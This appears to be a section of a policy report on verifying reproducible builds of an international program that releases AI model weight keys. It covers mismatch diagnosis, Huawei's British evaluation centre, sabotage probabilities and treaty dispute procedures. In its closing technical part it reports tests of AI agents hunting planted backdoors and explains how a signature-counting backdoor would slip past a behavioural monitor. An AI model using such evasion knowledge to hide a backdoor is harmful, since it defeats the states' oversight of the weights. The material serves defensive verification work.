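If only one state's hash differs, that state's two build computers are a sensible place to look first. If both give the same unusual hash, a hardware fault is unlikely, but both may have the same wrong file on disk.

A split into two groups gives engineers the most evidence, because they can list what each group has in common. But a feature that fits the split may be a coincidence. Suppose the states divide three against four, and engineers compare 64 unrelated yes-or-no features of their builds. If each feature is as likely to be present as absent, about one will fit the split by chance. To test a suspected feature, the states would have to change it and see whether the hash changes too.

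When every state gets a different hash, no one can tell from the hashes whether one of the builds also contains a backdoor. Engineers have to remove the harmless differences between the builds and compare again.

An attack like the one on SolarWinds would produce the last pattern in the table, which rebuilding is meant to expose. In open-source software, the same pattern usually has an innocent cause. None of the 185 causes that Solarin and colleagues identified was tampering. The seven states would have less reason to expect an innocent cause, because they agree on the manifest before anyone builds.

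### The search, from cheap checks to expensive ones

Engineers should begin by rehashing the source and every file in the manifest, because two parties can easily build different source under the same version number. Dietrich and White describe two automated tools that rebuilt version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun. One used the commit (a recorded state of the source) labeled 1.5.2. The other used the commit that had started the release process, in which the version number was still 1.5.1, so its build ran without errors but produced the wrong version. The two tools used different repositories or commits for 186 of the 5,066 releases that both could rebuild.

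If the inputs are right, the state should repeat the build on the same machine. If the result changes between runs, the likely cause is something that varies by chance, such as a random number or the order in which parallel jobs finish. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026), the study of Docker images mentioned earlier, fixed the build settings and attributed 9.4% of the remaining mismatches to random or otherwise unpredictable data.

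Finding a rare variation takes many runs. Suppose a build gives an unusual hash 5% of the time, independently on each run. The chance that *n* runs all give the usual hash is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the unusual hash at least once.

| How often the unusual hash appears | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
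| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the release program takes five minutes to build, 59 repeats take about five hours. The best time to run them would be before the program's first release. If 5% of builds produced an unusual hash, at least one of seven honest states would get one about 30% of the time, and the others might suspect that state of lying.

Even hundreds of identical results on one machine do not rule out a cause of mismatches that stays constant on that machine, such as the order of files on its disk. Changing the conditions between builds helps, but only for the conditions someone thought to change, as Terceiro (2025) warns in the manual for debrepro, a Debian tool that builds a package twice under different conditions.

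Next, two states with different results swap environments. Suppose Canada's build has hash *x* and Japan's has hash *y*. Each sends the other an exact copy of its build disk and runs the copy it receives on its own computer.

| If the cause is on the disk | Canadian computer | Japanese computer |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian disk | *x* | *x* |
| Japanese disk | *y* | *y* |

If the cause is in the computer, its firmware or its clock, the Canadian computer will instead give *x* with either disk, and the Japanese computer will give *y*. A third hash would suggest that both the disk and the computer matter. The disk copy has to include the kernel, so a container is not enough. A state should run a rival's disk only on an offline machine that it is willing to discard.

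Engineers can then look inside the files with the standard tool, diffoscope. This "content-aware diff utility" (Reproducible Builds, 2025) unpacks archives layer by layer, turns machine code into readable instructions and lists the differences. It can find differences that simpler tools miss. In a 2025 case on Debian's development site, debdiff reported identical file lists for two versions of a package that did not match, while diffoscope showed a difference in the lists' details.

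The output can be overwhelming. *Need Help with duperemove in Debian* (Haber, 2025) asks other developers for help with a report of more than 20,000 lines, most of which made no sense to Haber. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus, 2025) ran diffoscope on 12,283 pairs of mismatched files. The median report was 102 kilobytes, and the largest was 3.4 gigabytes.

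One small cause can produce thousands of differences. If a compiler adds a single instruction near the start of a program, everything after it moves, and every reference to a later position may change. It is therefore often easier to look for the step in the build where the difference first appeared than to examine each difference in the finished program.

### The first divergent step

A build is a series of steps that each turn some files into others. If two states start from the same files and finish with different ones, at least one step must have produced different outputs from identical inputs. Engineers call the earliest of these the first divergent step. To find it, each state needs a record of its intermediate results.

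Suppose a build of the whole system image takes 40,000 steps in a fixed order. After each step, a state hashes the new output together with the previous hash. Each hash then covers everything that came before it, so once two states' hashes differ, they stay different. The states can now search by bisection:

1. They compare their hashes after step 20,000.
2. If these match, the first difference comes later. If not, it comes at or before step 20,000.
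3. They compare hashes at the middle of the remaining half, and repeat until one step is left.

Each comparison halves the number of candidates. Since 2¹⁵ is 32,768 and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, 16 comparisons are always enough for 40,000 steps.

For a build this size, the states could simply exchange the full lists of hashes, each about 1.3 megabytes at 32 bytes per hash. Bisection is more useful when recording every step is impractical, such as inside a single run of the compiler, which may execute billions of processor instructions.

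Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) used this search in a method called refereed delegation of computation. A client with a weak computer pays several other parties to run the same program. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree and reruns only that step. The client gets the right answer if at least one of the parties it paid is honest.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to disputes over training AI models. Hashing a large model after every training step would be slow, so the trainers record only a limited number of checkpoints. When two trainers disagree, they rerun the steps between the last matching checkpoint and the first mismatched one, recording more detail. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the reruns amount to less than 6% of the original work, and four rounds would cover 40,000 steps.

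Verde then narrows the dispute to one mathematical operation and compares what each trainer recorded for it. The same comparison would work for a build step:

- If the commands differ, the manifest shows which is right.
- If the input hashes differ, the manifest or the agreed output of an earlier step shows which is right.
- If the command and inputs match but the outputs differ, someone has to rerun the step.

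The seven states have no neutral referee, but they hardly need one because each can rerun a single step at home, which may take only seconds. If all seven now get the same output, a state that first reported a different one either misreported it or had a fault during its original build. If the output varies from run to run, the tool is unpredictable. If it varies only between types of computer, the processor or firmware affects the result, and engineers can examine the machine code of one small file instead of the whole binary.

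Arun and colleagues' guarantee depends on honest parties always getting identical results. Otherwise the referee could rule against an honest party because its hardware rounds numbers differently. If every party is dishonest, the referee will still accept one of their wrong answers. The states have a similar weakness if they all use the same subverted compiler, because rerunning the step would then confirm the backdoored result. They therefore have to test the compiler with diverse double-compiling (DDC) before rerunning the step.

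The build team must also keep intermediate hashes. If only the deployed binary differs and the team recorded no intermediate hashes, the states have nothing to bisect against. The states could require everyone, including the team, to commit to a full list of intermediate hashes along with the final one, so that nobody can change the list once a dispute begins.

### Exact identity or explained differences

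If engineers find the cause and it looks harmless, the states could accept the deployed binary or insist on a new one that matches exactly.

Shi, Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked for Huawei, argue in *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* that engineers should accept some differences once they have explained them. Huawei's products have thousands of developers and hundreds of code changes a day. Removing some differences would weaken security, because they come from protections such as digital signatures and address randomization, which moves a program's data around in memory to make attacks harder. In one case a memory address affected a value that the build wrote into a database file, so the file changed with every build. Some outside suppliers also refuse to make their software reproducible, as the developers of Ghostscript, a document-processing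 program, did.

One process, applied to three Huawei systems and 2,218 packages from CentOS, a version of Linux, removes the causes of mismatches where it can. It also intercepts requests for values such as the time and returns a fixed answer. Engineers document any differences that remain. The share of verified files rose from under 50% to 100% in the Huawei systems and from 85% to 99% in the CentOS packages. A file counts as verified if engineers have explained its differences, so 100% does not mean that every file matched.

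Alert fatigue is another argument for tolerating some mismatches. Dietrich and White point out that if most alarms are harmless, engineers stop reading them and miss the real one. This is a serious problem for anyone checking thousands of Python packages, most of which fail to match, but it is a weak reason to tolerate mismatches in one small program whose owners can fix them all.

The case for exact identity is that anyone can check it and nobody has to interpret it. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) sets out four levels of strictness for comparing compiled Java files:

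| Level | What counts as equal |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same bytes |
| 2 | The same instructions, ignoring reordering and parts that do not affect execution |
| 3 | Different instructions with the same effect |
| 4 | Files that are similar enough |

Only level 1 guarantees that two programs behave alike. Even reordering can change how a program behaves, since some programs inspect their own structure while running. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same, so any looser test relies on rules that people have written.

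A strict comparison rejects many harmless files. The same study compared 14,156 pairs of Java packages that different organizations had built from equivalent source, and 26.5% of the pairs differed. In more than half of the individual files that differed, a list of constants had the same entries in a different order. However, Malka and Engelen cite a study in which more than 90% of over 80,000 Nix packages were reproducible bit for bit, which suggests that an exact match is a realistic requirement for a program designed to be reproducible.

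Researchers have tried normalizing files before comparing them, which means converting them to a standard form, for example by sorting lists and deleting timestamps. Of the 12,283 mismatched Java files that Sharma and colleagues examined, an existing Google tool could make 9.5% match. Their own tool, which had rules for more causes of mismatches, raised this to 26.9%. *DALEQ* (2025) describes a tool that compares the instructions in Java files and records which rules it used to declare two files equal. The tool greatly reduced the manual work of comparing builds from two vendors.

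A list of differences to ignore gives an attacker a way to hide a harmful change. Sharma and colleagues warn that faulty normalizing can erase a meaningful difference and produce a false match. Suppose the seven states agree to ignore the build date in the release program. If the program also uses that date to decide whether a government's signing key has expired, someone who changes the date can make an expired, stolen key work again, and the comparison will still pass.

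Files that seem harmless are the obvious place to hide malicious code. The xz attack hid it in test files, which a tired reviewer would readily put on an ignore list.

An attacker may also target the comparison tool. Dietrich and White's tool for Python packages adds its own labeled entries, including hashes of the normalized files. An attacker could write fake entries to make a malicious package appear to match a clean one, so the tool renames any such entries it finds and issues a warning. Dietrich and White argue that their rules remove only information that cannot affect behavior. People have checked this by reviewing the rules, but there is no machine-checked proof.

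For the release program, the states can avoid most of this dispute by demanding explanations they can test. Sharma and colleagues distinguish builds that engineers can modify to give identical output from builds whose differences they can only document, and the states could insist on the first kind. If the build team says it used the wrong date, every state should be able to set that same date and get the deployed binary exactly. If the cause was a random number, the team can publish the number. The date or number is then added to the manifest, and rebuilds that use it count as ordinary matches.

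If the build team used an unlisted version of a library, adding that version to the manifest may produce an exact match. But the library may contain a backdoor, so reviewers have to check it as carefully as the original inputs. If nobody can reproduce the deployed binary, building a new release is probably easier than persuading seven governments that the remaining differences are harmless.

### Automated diagnosis and the search for backdoors

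In the first part of their study, Solarin and colleagues diagnosed 48 mismatches by hand, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each to read diffoscope's output and the developers' build instructions. An AI agent did the rest of the analysis. It accepted a cause if correcting it made the files more similar, and a second agent reviewed its conclusions. This test would be too weak for the seven states, because correcting a wrong timestamp would make the files more similar even if one of them also had a backdoor. The states could still use the agent but require the files to match completely.

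Other tools are meant to detect whether a difference is malicious. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary comparison tool to find the functions that had changed between two versions of a program. A language model summarized each changed function and rated how sensitive its behavior was, for example whether it opened network connections or read passwords. The model then assessed the whole update based on the functions it had rated most sensitive.

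The researchers tested this on 392 updates to six open-source programs, after adding ransomware or other malware to three-quarters of them. With the best model, GPT-5 mini, 98% of the updates the system flagged were malicious, but it missed 36% of the malicious ones. In ordinary use, where attacks are rare, a larger share of its alarms would be false. In a separate test on xz, it gave the backdoor's functions high ratings.

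Finding a backdoor without a clean version to compare against is harder. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted fairly obvious backdoors in network programs for *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, and gave AI agents only the compiled files and some analysis tools. The best model found 49% of the backdoors. On clean files, the models reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. The full results, in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, include one model that found 46% and raised no false alarms.

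In one failure especially relevant to rival states, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function containing a backdoor and identified that it ran a command, but treated this as a normal feature of the program. It did not check where the command came from, which was a network message from outside. The success rates in these tests are probably out of date, since the models date from early 2026 or before and current ones are much more capable. The states would also have an easier task because they would be comparing two builds of the same source, where almost nothing should differ.

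Another approach is to run both versions and compare their behavior. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that feeds many automatically generated inputs to the new version of a program for ten minutes. It records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Lily raises an alarm if an input leads to a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not make for the same input.

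| | Backdoors detected | False alarms on safe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Single code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |

Lily also narrowed the code that a person had to read to fewer than a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions.

Lily would probably miss the most dangerous backdoor in the release program, one that counts a single government's signature as five. The program would release the key through the same operating-system requests it makes after five genuine approvals, so Lily would raise no alarm. The automatically generated inputs would also almost never include a valid signature, so the backdoor would probably not run during the test. Even if these tools find nothing, the states still have no good reason to accept a binary that they cannot reproduce.

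## Britain's attempts to rebuild Huawei's software

Huawei supplied equipment to most of Britain's big phone and broadband operators. From 2011, a security centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, tried to show that the binaries running in that equipment came from the source code Huawei had handed over. The centre took six or seven years to verify the first product. The seven states would face a much easier version of the same problem, because their build process, unlike Huawei's, would be designed for outside checking.

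### Who ran the centre and who paid

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded HCSEC. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led for the government, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC had the final say on which products HCSEC examined. HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019, who generally needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services.

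Huawei and GCHQ chose the centre's director together. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, Huawei drafted the job description for the director who started in 2015, and GCHQ agreed to it. A GCHQ official chaired the interview panel, Huawei's global head of cyber security sat on it, and Huawei approved the panel's choice in Shenzhen.

The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The NCSC's chief executive chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from Huawei's British subsidiary, the centre, several government departments, and operators such as BT and Vodafone. The terms of reference in the Board's *Annual Report 2021* call for consensus but give GCHQ the final decision if members disagree. The Board adopted its reports unanimously, so Huawei's own executives endorsed some very harsh findings, which makes those findings more credible.

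The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major problem, though Huawei was often late with equipment (in six of nine cases in 2020). The auditors did not assess the technical work.

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019. Because Huawei owned the centre, the listing came to cover it too and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new Huawei-owned company that was not on the list. Any of the seven states that imports its build tools could face similar delays, so it should store the tools before a dispute starts.

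### From no verified builds to eight

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the centre did not have all the source code. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2020*, a team at Huawei's headquarters had extracted only the code for features that British operators had bought. The centre was therefore compiling different code from what Huawei compiled.

In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide the full code and build environments, and "binary equivalence" for all its products. Binary equivalence is a looser standard than a reproducible build. The Board's *Annual Report 2019* defines it as building a binary "equivalent to (not necessarily identical to)" the one Huawei released in China. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to explain any differences easily.

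Huawei sent all its source code again in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and every new package contained more code than before. Engineers from Huawei and the centre then worked on four pilot products. By the Board's *Annual Report 2018*, they could reliably rebuild one of the four, a piece of broadband equipment, and the Board expected to cover every product by mid-2020.

A year later, no British operator had been able to install the verified version, because it depended on versions of other software that the operators' networks could not provide. The centre had not finished checking the other three pilots. The 2019 report cast doubt on the value of continuing, and the centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning Huawei's build process from scratch would be better.

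Results then improved quickly. The centre had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019, and Huawei committed to cover official releases of all carrier products sold to Britain from December 2020. The 2020 report still described binary equivalence as "a bespoke project, rather than a consistent output of Huawei's build process", and the NCSC doubted that it would last. The 2021 report credited Huawei with eight product builds during 2020, without making clear whether these were new, and repeated the commitment. That report covers only 2020, which is too early to show whether Huawei kept the commitment.

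The Board's overall verdict did not correspond to the number of verified builds. According to the government's summary, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the Board's 2017 report was as positive as its 2016 report.

| Annual report | Builds verified | Board's view of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | Sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | None | Sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | One | Limited assurance |
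| 2019 | One | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight during 2020 | Better assurance expected under a new telecoms security law |

The Board was most confident when the centre had verified nothing, even though its 2017 report had already described the missing source code and the failure to get consistent builds. Trying to rebuild the products forced the centre to examine how Huawei made software, and it found worse problems than the Board had assumed.

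By 2020 the limited rating was based mainly on the quality of the code, which rebuilding does not measure. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband access equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

### Bad engineering or sabotage

The Board asked the centre to find out why Huawei's builds were so hard to repeat. The 2019 report lists the main causes:

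- The virtual machines that Huawei used for builds were not clean at the start, and many contained leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some compilers gave varying output, or optimized code differently depending on an environment variable.
- Components with the same version number contained significant differences.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments.

One version of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The centre had described many of the build problems in 2016. Huawei rejected its findings at the time, but later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software development.

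The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects, but that judgment does not rule out tampering that the centre missed. According to the same report, nobody could be confident that the binaries in British networks had been built from the source code the centre had examined. When nearly every build fails to match for innocent reasons, one more mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering, so sabotage would have been hard to detect.

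Britain kept using the equipment under "limited assurance". The NCSC considered this tolerable because it understood the defects fairly well and could, in an emergency, tell Huawei how to fix them. Most operators had also arranged their networks so that outsiders could not easily reach the vulnerable equipment. Limited assurance would be less tolerable for the release program, because if it wrongly releases the key to a model's weights, no later repair can get the weights back.

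### Huawei's method and its numbers

Before Huawei developed the process that Shi and colleagues describe, its engineers looked for the causes of mismatches by hand and could correct only timestamps. The new process combines three strategies: removing the cause of a difference ("remediation"), giving the build tools fixed values ("controlling") and documenting what remains ("interpretation"). For controlling, an extra library intercepts the tools' requests, so the source code does not need to change. Engineers also keep a list of exceptions, because a fixed time can break a build that uses the clock to give temporary files different names.

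The headline result, a rise from under 50% to 100% of files verified, describes only one of the three Huawei systems.

| System | Identical files before | Identical files after | Files with explained differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, platform A | 32% | 100% | 0 |
| First system, platform B | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Second system | 83% | 99.70% | 6 |
| Third system | 88% | 99.99% | 1 |
| CentOS packages | 85.87% | 94.56% | 5,021 |

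The first system is also much smaller than the third, with 65 files across both platforms compared with more than 72,000. The Huawei results are still impressive, since only seven files needed an explanation. The CentOS figure of 99% depends much more on explanations. The 5,021 files were drivers for the operating system's kernel that differed because they contained digital signatures.

These percentages come from running the same build twice in the same environment. They show that Huawei's process was consistent, but not that its output matched what Huawei had shipped. Outside auditors checked for that match in the three systems, one of them on two platforms, and in four others. Shi and colleagues say these are the eight builds in the Board's 2020 report.

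The auditors were not fully independent of Huawei. It gave them the interception lists, the documentation and a system image, such as a virtual machine, containing the source code, compiler and other tools. Auditors could edit the lists to see what each entry did, but the method assumes that they and Huawei use the same image. A match therefore shows that Huawei's source and tools produce its binary, but does not rule out a backdoor in the compiler Huawei supplied. The interception library would also be a good place to hide one, since it controls some of the information the build tools receive.

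The check did not cover other companies' commercial packages. Huawei could not get their source code, so it recorded only their names and versions. The seven states should accept no precompiled components of this kind in the release program. Each state should also assemble its own build system from the files in the manifest instead of taking an image from the build team.

### One customer and one supplier

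Huawei wanted to keep selling to British operators, which gave Britain leverage that the seven states would lack. Even so, three years passed between Huawei's promise of full code and the eight verified builds. The decisive change in British policy came in July 2020, when the government responded to tighter American sanctions by announcing that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC was concerned that the new American rules would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some products.

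Britain also had no other government's rebuild to compare with its own. In 2019 four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and so could not use analysis done abroad. The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018) warned that the 2018 report was not reassuring for anyone worried about Huawei's role in Australia's 5G network, but Australians likewise could not assume that British findings applied to the software they would receive.

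A mismatch in Banbury showed only that the centre and Huawei had different files. If all seven states rebuild the same version of the release program, they can also see which results agree. But after a mismatch, Britain could decide what to do about its own networks, with GCHQ holding the final vote on the Board. In a group of equals, no state would have that authority over the shared control system.

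## What the states do while a mismatch is unresolved

When a rebuild of the release program does not match, the seven states have to decide whether to keep using the program while engineers look for the cause. The search may take weeks, and if the cause is a backdoor, it could leak the model's weights in minutes.

### Error or malice

A hash may fail to match because of a covert attack, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a computer's memory, or a bug in the checking software, and states can't tell which from the hash alone. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. If states dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, attackers have a ready excuse, but treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya compares this second mistake to the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

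Cankaya recommends testing the system before use to learn which false alarms are typical. The states should also agree in advance on a procedure that requires increasing disclosure until it reaches a verdict of error or malice. Cankaya does not supply this procedure, because what "investigation" means is partly a political question. Cankaya instead asks readers what nuclear and chemical arms control might teach.

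Other proposals for AI agreements include steps that states could use while a mismatch is unresolved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban large-scale AI training, requires a state that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the complaint is still unresolved, the treaty's Executive Council can call technical sessions or approve an inspection.

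*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists increasingly severe responses to inconclusive evidence. Inspectors can ask for clarification, examine the suspicious site more closely, use more intrusive methods, or demand that computing clusters shut down during the investigation. Governments can also impose a partial penalty, so that no one can escape punishment by splitting a large violation into small ones that are each hard to prove.

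*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The three tools it discusses at length gather and cross-check information, and are better for noticing a discrepancy than for explaining one. The seven states would still have to work out for themselves how to reach a verdict after a hash check fails.

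### How likely a mismatch is to mean sabotage

Suppose that attackers subvert 0.1% of releases and that an honest rebuild always exposes this. Suppose also that a rebuild of a genuine binary fails to match 2% of the time for innocent reasons. Out of 100,000 releases, 100 are subverted, and all of these cause mismatches. Of the 99,900 genuine ones, about 1,998 also cause mismatches. The chance that a mismatch means subversion is therefore

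100 / (100 + 1,998) ≈ 4.8%.

A government that knows only that its own rebuild failed should consider an innocent cause about 20 times as likely as sabotage. Both inputs to this estimate are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of releases that attackers subvert. If that share were 1%, the probability of sabotage would be about 34%.

Results from the other states can raise or lower the chance that a mismatch means subversion. Suppose the other six all report a match, and only a tenth of subverted binaries would get six such reports, through lies or a shared fault. The chance that the lone mismatch means subversion is then about 0.6%. Suppose instead that only two states have finished and neither matches. If innocent mismatches occur independently, the chance of subversion is about 71%. If half the risk of an innocent mismatch comes from something both states share, such as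 an incomplete manifest, the chance of subversion is about 9%.

The longer a mismatch stays unexplained, the more suspicious it becomes, because engineers rule out innocent causes over time. This table assumes that engineers never mistake an attack for an innocent error.

| Share of innocent mismatches the search would have explained | Innocent ones left | Subverted releases left | Chance of subversion |
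|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,998 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 200 | 100 | 33% |
| 99% | 20 | 100 | 83% |

A mismatch still unexplained after three weeks of competent work is much more alarming than a new one, although officials may well be used to it by then.

The states can also make mismatches more informative by removing innocent causes in advance. If the rate of innocent mismatches fell from 2% to 0.1%, a single mismatch would have a 50% chance of being caused by subversion. When Britain checked Huawei's software, almost nothing matched, so a mismatch was little evidence of subversion.

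### Before and after installation

If a mismatch appears before operators install a new version, the states can usually keep running the last version that matched. Debian already does this when a new version of a package stops being reproducible. The main drawback for the release program is delay.

The choice is harder if the new version repairs a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. If the harm would be similar either way, the states should compare the chance that the new version is subverted with the chance that someone exploits the old flaw while they wait. If both are high, they should stop using the release program altogether.

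The five-match threshold lets operators install a version even if two states disagree. A delay of perhaps three days after the fifth match would be sensible, so that a state with a different result could publish its file and the others could look at it before the new program handles any keys.

When the program is already running, engineers should check which hash has changed. If the control system still reports the hash that the states approved, but one state's later routine rebuild does not match it, the most likely cause is a change in that state's stored tools, and the earlier matches still count. If the control system reports a hash that nobody approved, the states should suspend the program immediately, because a stray timestamp in a laboratory's rebuild cannot change the hash that the control system reports.

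In less obvious cases, the choice of default will favor some states over others.

| Default | What happens | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Last matched version | Operators keep or restore the older program | States that dislike the new version, and anyone who knows a flaw in the old one |
| Extra monitoring | The program keeps running, but delegates check the signatures for each key release on separate computers | States that need the model most, and whoever planted a backdoor |
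| Suspension | The program releases no more keys, but machines already running the model continue | States whose machines are already running |
| Halt | The model stops everywhere | States with a strong model of their own, and any state that wants the agreement to fail |

The states can choose by comparing expected losses. For each default,

expected loss = *C* + *p* × *s* × *L*,

where *C* is the cost of the default itself, *p* is the chance that the binary is subverted, *s* is the share of attacks that would still succeed, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose that losing the weights would cost 1,000 units.

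| Default | *C* | *s* | Loss if *p* = 0.6% | Loss if *p* = 4.8% | Loss if *p* = 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | 0 | 100% | 6 | 48 | 830 |
| Extra monitoring | 2 | 50% | **5** | 26 | 417 |
| Suspension | 10 | 10% | 11 | **15** | 93 |
| Halt | 60 | 0% | 60 | 60 | **60** |

With these invented costs, extra monitoring is best when *p* is between 0.4% and 2%, suspension between 2% and 50%, and a halt above 50%. Restoring the last matched version may be better than any of these, but only if that version has no serious known flaw. Otherwise a state could report a false mismatch to force everyone back to a program it knows how to break.

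Governments will disagree about the harms. A state whose hospitals depend on the model will consider a suspension far more harmful than a state with its own model will. States should therefore agree on the thresholds before the first dispute, while none of them knows which side it will be on.

### What chemical-weapons inspectors do with unclear results

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) face a similar problem when they test a sample for a banned substance. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, they divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one, the inspectors use two on site, and they set aside the other five in case outside laboratories need them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* require at least two laboratories for any off-site analysis.

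These rules provide no way to choose between two laboratories that disagree. OPCW staff include all the results in the final report, with details of each laboratory's equipment and methods, and inspectors may attach differing observations. If uncertainties remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the inspected state to clarify them. If that fails, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a committee of member governments. The disagreement then becomes a political matter, though the governments have the full technical record.

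Unlike a chemical sample, a binary can be copied perfectly and never runs out. Each of the seven states can therefore keep every file from every rebuild, and any engineer can repeat a comparison years later. Logs on a build machine are easier to lose, since one careless administrator can erase them.

A quality check can itself cause a dispute, as one did in 2018. After a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, the OPCW used four laboratories, two to test samples from the victims and two to test samples from the surroundings. Their results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then publicly named one of the laboratories, in the Swiss town of Spiez, and said it had found a different agent, BZ. The director-general replied that the OPCW had put a chemical used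 to make BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work, according to CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent*.

The seven states could also use control samples by sending one another test programs with planted differences. To avoid a similar dispute, whoever prepares a test should commit to a hash of its description before sending it. This would prevent anyone from passing off a planted difference as real, or dismissing a real one as a test.

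The OPCW also tests its laboratories regularly. OPCW (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories and their ratings. A suspended laboratory no longer receives authentic samples but may do other work (OPCW 2023). One of the 26 laboratories on the 2023 list was suspended. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories work on a particular case (OPCW, *Designated Laboratories*). The seven states could not copy this secrecy, because everyone knows who the rebuilders are.

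### How treaties move from a question to a decision

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state can question another state directly or through the Executive Council. The draft AI treaty adapts this procedure but shortens the time for a reply because AI develops quickly.

| Stage | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
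| Explanation | Within 10 days | Within 5 days |
| Expert help | The Council may have a group of experts examine the evidence | The Council may call closed technical sessions |
| Inspection on demand | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council votes against it within 12 hours | Needs consensus in the Council |
| Continued doubt | After 60 days, a state may request a special session of all members | The Council rules, with no set deadline |

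The rule on inspections matters most for rivals. If inspections need consensus, a Council member can block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Seven states would have to adapt this rule, because blocking an inspection would take six votes and only five states could vote. Requiring four of those five votes to block an inspection would be reasonable.

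In the convention's early years, governments accused one another of violations without asking for these inspections, and some officials worried that the threat of inspection would lose its credibility if nobody used it. The seven states could avoid this by holding a joint rebuild every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so that asking for one is not seen as an accusation.

Nuclear arms control offers a milder approach. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission to discuss questions about their first missile treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes a 1985 study by Krass, who wanted such commissions to deal "promptly and objectively with any ambiguities, misunderstandings or technical violations". Krass thought their whole purpose should be to preserve agreements and build confidence. A commission of engineers would suit the seven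 states well because most mismatches will be technical. Its members would also already know each other when a serious mismatch occurred.

To resolve some unclear findings, the IAEA can remeasure a facility's entire stock of nuclear material, which it describes as slow and expensive. Rebuilding the release program from scratch takes much less work, so the states can do it routinely.

### A procedure for the seven states

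The following procedure combines these precedents with the technical search for the first step where the builds diverge. No treaty contains this procedure, and its time limits are matters of judgment.

1. Within a day of a mismatch, the state sends the other six its binary, its signed list of intermediate hashes and the hash of its manifest. A bare claim of "no match" has no effect.
2. All seven states and the build team preserve their build disks and logs. The operators preserve the control system's record of key releases and the processor's signed reports.
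3. The interim default starts automatically, according to thresholds that the states have already agreed.
4. By day 5, every state repeats its build on both of its computers and publishes the results.
5. By day 14, engineers from the disputing states and at least two others search for the cause together. If they rule out most innocent causes, the interim default becomes stricter.
6. By day 21, if they have not found the cause, all seven states attend a witnessed rebuild on neutral ground.
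7. By day 25, the engineers report that they have explained the mismatch, that the binary is false, or that they do not know. Anyone who disagrees can attach a separate account.
8. On day 30, if the mismatch is still unexplained, the states retire the binary and build a new release, without requiring anyone to accept blame.

The last step keeps the search for a culprit from delaying the repair. The states can agree to stop using a file even if they disagree about what is wrong with it. The new release should use different versions of any suspect tools, and the states would first have to check those versions with diverse double-compiling (DDC). If no matched version is safe to run in the meantime, the release program must stay suspended.

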